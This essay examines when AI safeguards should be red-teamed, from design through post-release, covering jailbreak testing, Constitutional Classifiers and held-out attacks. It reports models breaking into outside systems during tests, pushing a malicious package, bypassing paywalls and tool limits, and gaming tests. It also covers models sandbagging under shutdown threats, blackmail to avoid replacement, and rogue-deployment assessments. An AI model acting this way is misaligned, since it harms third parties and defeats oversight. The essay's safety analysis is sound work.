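METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that powerful AI needs earlier testing than products such as cars. Crash tests only need to happen before a car goes on sale, because an unsold car endangers almost nobody. METR describes three dangers that an AI model can pose before its release. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. METR wants developers to have tested a model for dangerous abilities by the time staff start using it widely. It thinks tests before public release are probably still necessary.

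Red teaming the safeguards helps very little against theft of the model's weights, since a thief can remove the safeguards. An early capability test is more useful because it can show the company that it is about to have a model worth stealing. METR points out that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can switch off a public service, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

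Misuse by employees is closer to what safeguards are meant to prevent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, suggests that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones, though it calls this speculative. In a later case of missing safeguards, Anthropic's contractor chats went without biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months. METR's essay gives no case of an employee using a model to cause serious harm, so this part of the premise is only plausible.

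There is much better evidence that unreleased models can do damage by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

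One of the three models was a research model that Anthropic never intended to release, so a pre-release test would never have happened. SecurityWeek reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first review had missed the batch of transcripts that contained it.

Anthropic found two recurring problems in these cases. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 worked persistently to get a malicious package onto PyPI, the public site that Python programmers use to download and share code.

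These break-ins support the premise that harm can begin before release, but all four happened during tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' normal cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. A properly isolated test environment would have prevented the break-ins, and more testing of the same kind could have caused more of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour seen in tests and internal work: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much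 less serious than the break-ins and says their real-world impact was minimal.

Claude did all of this without being jailbroken, so a test that counts refusals of harmful requests would probably have missed it. A red team looking for such behaviour has to give the agent an ordinary task, put a barrier in its way and see whether it stops. The October cases are only moderate evidence for testing before release in particular, because an agent that gets around a paywall for its developer might do the same for a customer.

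For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

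The companies could leave the exercise silently and remove non-public information from the report. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to preserve its working relationships. These conditions more likely made the companies look better than worse. But the timing of the exercise is a useful model for early testing. METR examines whatever a company is using internally at the time and plans to repeat this periodically, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by postponing a release.

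Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a page setting out the group's policy work, goes further by recommending evaluations before, during and after training, and a safety case before internal deployment. The whole procedure that Clymer and colleagues designed for public release would then happen earlier, and the threats would be employees and the model itself. The safety case would need different evidence, because the number of hours a novice needs to jailbreak a model reveals little about an agent with company passwords.

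### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted an experimental precaution of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better AI systems.

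The commitment implies that internal use can be risky enough to delay. But it covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the model for other work on the first day. The 14 days also begin after training, when earlier checkpoints may already have been in use. The commitment does not require the model to pass any test before the period ends.

Critics have mostly objected to the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a decisive level of ability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement.

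Both are concerned with the overall pace of AI. Two weeks is a short time for testing, but it has some value. A red teamer who worked eight hours every day would have 112 hours, which is barely enough to find a universal jailbreak that takes 100 hours to build, and leaves almost no time to repair the safeguard and attack it again. An automated red team could do much more in the same period.

### Do late fixes cost more?

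Advocates of early testing often say that a flaw costs ten or a hundred times as much to fix after release as at the design stage. The claim comes from software engineering, where Barry Boehm made it famous with data from large projects of the 1970s. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Victor Basili still wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive, but they put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Many people quote only the first figure. Others credit a popular version of the claim to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, but Laurent Bossavit, a software consultant who looked for the original research, traced that version to notes from a training course.

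Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* They used records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014 to compare the effort needed to fix problems soon after they arose with the effort needed in later phases. Later repairs were not consistently or substantially harder. The researchers suggest that the delay effect may be a relic of older methods, or occur only in some kinds of project.

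The study's data came from teams using a disciplined development process in which engineers logged their time. Less careful teams might see the effort of fixing a problem rise more steeply with delay. The study measured only that effort, not the harm a problem causes until it is fixed. A jailbreak might take an afternoon to patch at any stage but do far more harm once a million people have access to the model. The study therefore refutes the fixed multiplier, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless.

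No comparable study covers AI safeguards. It makes more sense to ask which repairs become impossible or much weaker after a certain point:

| Repair | Easiest time | What remains possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Before the main training run | A new training run, or attempts to make the finished model forget |
| Refusal training | After the main training run | Further training at almost any time |
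| Text classifiers | Before launch | Replacement or retraining while the service runs |
| Monitoring stored conversations | Before the first user arrives | Monitoring from then on, but not of deleted conversations |
| Protecting the weights | Before there are weights to steal | Protection of the company's copy, but not recovery of a stolen one |
| Withholding the weights from the public | Before publication | None for the copies that people have downloaded |

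Filtering training data is the best example of a fix that has to come early. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on dual-use biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat material, far more than models whose safeguards were added after training, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around much of the protection.

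Even here, a developer that did not filter its training data can still block the same subject with classifiers if it hosts the model. Filtering matters most for a model whose weights are public or stolen, because the developer cannot add a classifier to copies that other people run. Filtering would be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps heavily with what an ordinary programmer needs.

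This example is also hard to use as a justification for red teaming checkpoints, because by the time a checkpoint exists, the model has already learned from at least some of the data. An attack on the checkpoint can show that the filter was too weak, but only the next model can benefit fully from a better one. To improve the filter in time for the current model, the developer has to examine the plan or train a small trial model first.

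### Starting at the design stage

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teams should do that kind of work. They say that attacking a finished model misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The red team examines the whole system at each stage, which they call macro-level red teaming, and attacks the model itself at the micro level. The team should use what it learns at each level to change what it looks for at the other.

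At the start of a project, the red team asks whether AI is needed, who might misuse the system and what it must never do. At the design stage, the team checks that engineers are building in monitoring and controls, because adding them later is harder. It then looks for ways to poison or leak the training data, and for weaknesses in outside software and in the development environment. After deployment, it examines how updates could fail and whether false alarms have led staff to ignore real ones. Its work continues when the system is retired, because old backups may still contain private data.

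For a model that can help with biology, this could mean asking before training which papers to exclude, whether the serving software will let probes read activations, and how long to keep conversations. Discussing these questions takes a few meetings, and the answers can determine which safeguards are available a year later.

The proposal uses the term "red teaming" far more broadly than usual. Much of it is what companies already call risk assessment or security review, and a team responsible for everything from business motives to data destruction may have little time left to test for jailbreaks. Majumdar and colleagues also argue for red teaming from inception without comparing projects that started then with projects that started later. They acknowledge that their plan requires organisational changes and tools that don't yet exist, and that lessons from cybersecurity may not apply to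 systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

Their best point still holds despite these doubts. Developers make some of the decisions that limit a safeguard before there is anything to attack, and they can question those decisions as an attacker would, whether or not they call this red teaming.

### How many rounds a safeguard needs

In each round of repair, the red team finds an attack, engineers work out why it succeeded and retrain the model or a classifier, and then they check that the attack fails and that legitimate users can still get answers. If a round takes two weeks, ten rounds take 20 weeks and have to begin long before launch, whereas ten one-day rounds, the pace of Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer, fit into the last month. The argument for starting early therefore depends on how fast a company can repair its safeguards as well as on how many repairs they need.

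FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and observed that the strongest safeguards followed more than a year of iteration. This is what we would expect if repeated attack and repair works, but it doesn't establish that iteration was the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI differ from their competitors in other ways, including how much they spend on safeguards and how many harmless requests they are willing to block. A company that cares more about misuse will probably do all of these things, and two companies are too few to separate the effects.

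Much of that iteration also took place in public. Anthropic's classifiers improved partly because outsiders attacked products already on sale. So the observation is a reason to do many rounds of repair, but it doesn't show that they have to come before release. A developer that released a weak safeguard and patched it for a year might end up with an equally strong one, although its users could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

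Time alone isn't enough, since xAI's Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in only one of FAR.AI's five domains. Timm and colleagues also argue that developers with weaker safeguards could stop common jailbreaks by adopting publicly described defences that competitors already use. If they are right, a company starting today can skip some of the rounds the pioneers needed. It would still have to fit the defences to its own model and check them against attacks the pioneers never saw.

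OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is closer to a controlled test. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, usually resisted an attack that had nearly always worked on GPT-5.1. This shows that repair can work against a known attack, but not whether ten rounds of testing and repair work better than one long round. A laboratory could test this by giving two copies of the same model equal red-team hours, repairing one copy ten times along the way and the other once at the end, and then attacking both with new methods.

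### Pressure to ship

A developer that finds a serious weakness a week before launch has to delay the launch, rush a fix or interpret the result optimistically. If it finds the weakness six months before launch, it has time to assign someone to fix it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some staff and outside groups for testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its process more efficient.

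That account relies largely on anonymous testers, who may have reasons unrelated to safety for resenting the lost time. But it fits the incentives, and it suggests that starting late can leave problems undetected as well as make them inconvenient to fix. Nobody has published a comparison of how often developers fix weaknesses found early and those found late, so the size of the effect is unknown.

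Companies do sometimes pause training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training after the break-ins and moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. But real break-ins at other organisations are harder to ignore than a red team's report of a new jailbreak.

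Early findings can also be easy to put off. An engineer who learns in March that role-play prompts can get the model to answer harmful requests may say that the classifiers will catch them in August. If the classifiers miss those requests too, the team faces the late fix that early testing was supposed to prevent. Every finding, early or late, needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat test.

### Testing an unfinished system

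One objection is that checkpoints change, so test results go out of date. Even released versions of the same model can differ a lot. For example, Franco's rewritten requests succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, though the Fable 5.1 test used a newer attacker model. An unfinished checkpoint may differ even more from the released model. OpenAI ran some capability tests of o1, its first full reasoning model, on an early checkpoint, which did worse on some of those tests than the preview version already on sale.

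Successful attacks stay useful for longer than failed ones. An attack that works in March may reveal a gap in the training examples, and the developer can save it and easily rerun it on every later checkpoint. If testing in March finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the August checkpoint will have none. When testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer can allow for this by acting before the model's score reaches the level that worries experts. If that level is completing 50 per cent of a task, for example, the developer might tighten security when a checkpoint completes 30 per cent.

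Early tests also have to run without some of the final safeguards, but some layers can be tested sooner than others. A text classifier reads ordinary text, so a red team can attack it with answers from an older helpful-only model before the new model is ready. The team can test sign-up checks and logging without any model, but it has to wait for the new model to test a probe.

Early tests of separate parts can show engineers which part is weak, but they can't show how far the parts' failures overlap. A developer therefore shouldn't multiply the parts' failure rates and present the result as a measure of the finished product's strength.

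### Held-out attacks

A more serious objection is that early testing can make later test results misleading. Developers train their safeguards on the attacks that red teams find. After that, a low success rate for the same attacks shows only that the training worked on those attacks, and new ones may still succeed.

The remedy is to hold out some attacks, keeping them away from everyone who trains or adjusts the safeguards. The developer trains the safeguards on one set of attacks and tests them on the other. If attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in the training set and 30 per cent in the held-out set, the safeguard has learned to recognise particular attacks instead of what makes them dangerous.

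Suppose a red team has 200 attacks, with 20 variations on each of ten tricks. If the developer splits them at random, both sets will contain variations of every trick, so a safeguard that has learned only those ten tricks will pass. Holding out two or three entire tricks is a harder and fairer test. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that circulate online, so they built most of their attacks by adapting published mechanisms, as a competent attacker will.

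Other studies show why models need to be tested with unfamiliar methods. The model that He and colleagues trained against PISmith's attacks still often failed against an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's new attacks, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used in its training, so the test used new attacks from a familiar attacker.

Held-out attacks become a less reliable test when engineers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of a classifier, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose engineers compare 20 versions on the same 100 held-out attacks, and every version has a true miss rate of 10 per cent. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best-looking one will miss only about 5 attacks by luck. The engineers will choose it and report a failure rate of 5 per cent, although it is no better than the others. On a fresh set of attacks, it would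 miss around 10 per cent.

A careful developer therefore needs at least three sets of attacks, one for training, one for comparing versions, and a sealed one to be used once near the end. Building them takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, to support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks of a certain kind succeed, a developer needs about 300 independent attacks with no successes, and minor variations don't count as independent. Once engineers have studied the results, the sealed set becomes practice material too.

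A company could also use people as a held-out set by keeping one group of red teamers away from the project until the safeguards are nearly finished. They would bring their own habits and wouldn't know which attacks the engineers had prepared for. The company must not call them in early, even if the first team runs short of ideas.

### What early testing costs and risks

Early testing takes computing power and specialists' time that a developer could use elsewhere, and some of the work is wasted when the model changes. Programs can repeat known attacks on every checkpoint with little effort. Skilled testers are scarcer, so it makes sense to bring them in after changes that could matter, such as a new round of refusal training or a jump in the model's ability.

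Testing also creates risks. A thief or a careless tester could do the most harm with a checkpoint that has had little refusal training, and each outside organisation with access is another place where something can go wrong. The break-ins at three organisations began with one misunderstanding between a developer and its contractor. Britain's AI Security Institute, a specialist testing body, also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

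Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company added to check whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent tests of pre-release models. In tests that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to systems it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in to outside systems.

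*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations in October. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. An agent in a closed environment can't submit a form to a real agency, so testers who want to know whether it would try have to build a convincing copy of the website, including the fees, tokens and warnings it might try to get around.

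## The argument for testing the complete system before release

A red-team test provides evidence about the system the red team attacked. If the developer then ships the model with a different classifier, an extra tool or looser account rules, the result may not apply to the product. The argument for testing just before release is that the model, classifiers, tools and account rules all exist by then, so a red team can attack them together in the form customers will get.

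### How one part changes the results for the rest

Suppose a model tested alone answers 30 of 100 harmful requests, and a classifier that checks every answer blocks 29 of those 30. A red team that tested only the model would call the product unsafe, even though the product gives a harmful answer to only one request in 100. Then the developer adds a tool that lets the model save its answers to a file. If the classifier checks the chat but not the file, anyone who asks for a file can get all 30 answers. Separate tests of the model and the classifier would miss this change, because neither has changed.

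Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives results for both the Muse Spark model and Meta AI, the assistant that runs on it. Attacks asking for help with cybercrime succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time on the model and 8.2 per cent on the assistant. The model wrongly refused 11.0 per cent of harmless security questions, while the assistant refused 17.6 per cent in its slower "Thinking" mode and 30.3 per cent in its default mode. In these tests, the assistant's extra layers stopped few additional attacks and wrongly refused many more harmless questions, a problem that tests of the model alone would have missed.

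Tools can turn an acceptable weakness into a serious one. In April, Muse Spark complied with 26.0 per cent of the harmful multi-step tasks in a benchmark called AgentHarm, and hidden instructions hijacked it in 11.7 per cent of AgentDojo attacks. Meta reasonably treated these results as a baseline for future products, because most of the attacks needed tools that its chat assistant, Meta AI, didn't offer. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a July release that outside developers can connect to their own tools, so the same attacks now matter. The newer model's AgentDojo rate was 0.7 per cent. If Meta had connected the April model to those tools, its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable would no longer have applied.

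Meta couldn't test the complete system in July because every outside developer builds a different one. It tested how well the model resisted agent attacks on its own and advised developers to add outer defences, such as a strict list of permitted tools. When a company sells a model as a component, the developers who build on it have to test the finished products.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

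The best-documented example of testing a whole system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the rules to write example requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and the researchers train classifiers on them. Anthropic has tested several versions:

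| Version | People and effort | Breaches | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | High, no figure given |
| Redesign | Automated attacks only | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Not reported | Not reported |
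| 2026 version | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty for the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to work on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built. They spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours on testing (a 90 per cent interval based on usage logs) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

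The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the all-or-nothing goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports got half the detail an unprotected model gives on more than six questions. But many of the best attacks exploited the grader, either by asking a harmless version of the question or by getting a very long answer that collected points. When the researchers required the full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

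One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a mistake in how they had deployed the system. The mistake let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so only a test of the deployed system could reveal the fault.

Thousands of hours of red teaming had tested a prototype that refused too many requests for Anthropic to sell it as a product. The researchers then redesigned it, adding many more rules about harmless content, resetting the thresholds and building the classifiers from a smaller model. Refusals fell sharply, but partly because the new classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to all four subjects, the system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

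In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, using methods such as ciphers, role-play and innocent code words for dangerous chemicals. In the automated test of the redesign, no single way of transforming the text had got answers to every question, so people again found what fixed attacks had missed. The demonstration was also easier to beat than a real product, because participants learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

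Anthropic later adopted the exchange classifier, which cost 50 per cent more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the 2026 version this check is a probe, and it passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the refusal rate as 87 per cent lower than the original system's, comparing the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38-point increase reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent for the older design on production traffic, which would make the reduction about a third.

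The evidence that the 2026 version is harder to break is encouraging but thin, because it depends on attackers finding only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They found 5 in 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If the 2026 version were only as strong as the intermediate one, equally skilled attackers would have had a 48 per cent chance of finding at most one weakness. If it were only as strong as the older design, the chance would have been about 12 per cent. The 2026 version is therefore probably stronger than the older design, but it may be no stronger than the intermediate one.

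The choice of testers also matters. Participants in Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreak for the intermediate version, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated the system's strength.

### Why open weights make this stage decisive

Anthropic could patch Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards, because every request runs through servers that Anthropic controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a better version, but it can't recall or repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

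Suppose a pre-release test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious weakness. If a hosting company would find and fix that weakness within 30 days of launch, the expected period of exposure is at most three days. With open weights, the exposure lasts as long as anyone keeps a vulnerable copy. The developer therefore needs much stronger evidence before publishing the weights.

An open-weight release also needs a different test, because people who download the model can run it without classifiers, account checks or logs, and can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choice) until it stops refusing. The complete system is therefore the bare model plus anything a capable attacker might do to it. The red team should have permission to alter the weights and enough computing power to try. Safeguards built into the weights, such as those created by filtering the training data,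 have to withstand these alterations, and the red team can't count a hosted classifier as a safeguard.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark tests because it assumed users can't access the weights, which is reasonable for a hosted assistant. It also found that without safeguards the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological misuse, and it approved the release because of those safeguards. By Meta's reasoning, publishing the weights would probably have been too dangerous.

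Supporters of open release can reply that a new model adds little risk if attackers already have an equally capable one. In Meta's tests of the steps that hold weapon-makers back, one of three unnamed open models scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with Muse Spark's 50.0, while the other two scored 29 or less. The reply has some merit when such a model is already available, but it can't justify the first open release at a new level of ability, which nobody can undo.

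### Who tests, and whether they have to

Most pre-release testing is done by the developer or by outsiders whom the developer has agreed to admit. The main public arrangements had different legal standing in December 2026:

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing under Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Binding on providers of models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, as one way to show compliance with the Act |
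| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | Voluntary |
| Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary |
| Early government access under the US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary |
| Proposals in the US Congress | Not law |

The UK institute and CAISI both attacked versions of Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic's invitation. CAISI has agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

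The EU's duty is the firmest, but it lets the provider choose the tests. The Code of Practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, note that the Act doesn't specify which technical tests provide meaningful evidence about these risks. The method of combining results also matters. Across 18 models, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted the worst response to each test item instead of the average.

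The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, focuses on access. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not allow its use to create a compulsory licence, but a legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

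The release of GPT-5.6 makes this plausible. On June 26, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked for a staggered release. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". Two weeks earlier, a government directive had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

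Outsiders can't judge how good the government's tests are. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, even though their models can't be recalled after release.

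Members of Congress have proposed stronger government powers. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

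### Short windows, late changes and limited access

A short test can end before anyone finds the weakness. If Anthropic's public challenge had lasted five days, the company would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels. An earlier draft of the American order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. The signed order allows 30 days, in which one person working eight hours every day can put in 240 hours. About seven people would have to work at that rate all month to match the 1,736 hours spent on the 2026 version, and the developer would still need time for repairs and another test.

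Once a developer repairs a product, it is no longer the one that the red team attacked. Outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks for Muse Spark, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch. Meta warns that its results for Meta AI apply only near the launch date, because the underlying system changes often. A developer can handle small changes by rerunning every saved attack and having people attack the changed part, but a new tool or a much looser classifier requires another full test.

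A release date can be unclear because some users may get a model before it has been fully tested. Meta, for example, gave early checkpoints of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment but before the final one, with chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

Outsiders may also lack access to the real product. Meta tested its competitors' models through their programming interfaces, which can lack the filters and standing instructions in the companies' own apps. Meta also couldn't compare how often those models recognised that they were being tested, because it couldn't see their full reasoning. A useful outside test needs the production system, a version without safeguards for comparison, and records of which layer blocked each attempt. Without these, failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

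### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model often identified scenarios as "alignment tests", named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should choose the well-behaved action because someone was evaluating it.

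In its own tests of Muse Spark's conduct, Meta then used a classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion that it was being tested. The classifier found such signs in 17.6 per cent of samples on public benchmarks and 1.0 per cent on internal tests. The model's training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or Meta's internal scenarios may have looked more realistic.

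A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. In 3 of 20 evaluations, Meta found a statistically significant difference between samples where Muse Spark voiced this suspicion and samples where it didn't. One of the three checks whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer. Muse Spark correctly declined in 86.0 per cent of the samples where it voiced suspicion and 56.3 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour, since the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest to handle.

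None of the three evaluations measured dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in at most 2.1 per cent of samples from Meta's chemical and biological capability tests, and never in the refusal tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Meta asked directly, Muse Spark identified 33.1 per cent of chemical and biological tasks as tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 91.1 per cent. These rates could overstate the models' ability to recognise tests, because a model that always answered yes would score 100 per cent when every task is a test.

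If a model hides a dangerous ability, its developer could choose safeguards that are too weak. Meta told Muse Spark that it would immediately shut down models that showed too much expertise. The model's scores on chemical and biological questions then fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with significant drops on two of six tests. Meta found no convincing sign that the model underperformed without such pressure.

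Muse Spark 1.1's average rate of suspicion was 27.9 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for the April model, but Meta had changed the set of tests. On DeceptionBench, which appears in both sets, the rate fell from about 36 to 29 per cent. The new average is high mainly because of one test, in which an office agent can avoid replacement only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion in 75 per cent of those runs. It acted harmfully in 0.3 per cent of the suspicious runs and 4.1 per cent of the rest. Both rates are far below the April model's 47.7 per cent, so recognising the test probably explains little of the improvement.

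A model's ability to recognize tests is a smaller problem when testing misuse safeguards than when testing the model's own conduct. In one transcript, Muse Spark identified a familiar jailbreak as a red-teaming exercise and refused. It would presumably also refuse a criminal who pasted in the same text. The result is misleading if the test looks artificial in ways that a criminal's request wouldn't, such as by using the format of a public benchmark. A separate text classifier is less affected because it gives the same text the same score in a test as in use. To test the model's own refusals, red teams need private requests that resemble real conversations, and access to the model's reasoning to check whether it identified the request as a test.

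## The argument for continued testing after release

The main reason to keep testing a model after release is that release may increase the number of people who can attack its safeguards from a few hundred to many millions. Attack techniques also spread and improve, and the product keeps changing, so test results from launch week go out of date.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people with access to that model in the hundreds of millions. If just one in a million of 100 million users had the skill and desire to build a jailbreak, that would be 100 people. They would have no deadline and would cover more languages and professions than any red team.

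The developer is in a race with them. Suppose its red team would find a certain weakness after 10 days on average, and malicious outsiders after 30. If both search independently and at a steady rate, the red team's chance of being first is

(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/30) = 75%

The red team's chance falls to 23 per cent if release makes the outsiders ten times as fast and the team carries on as before. It falls to zero if the team stops work at launch.

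A safeguard can also become less effective without changing, because attack methods improve. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that can make progress even when the target reveals only whether it has blocked a message. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes this as the start of an easier period for attackers. In April, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

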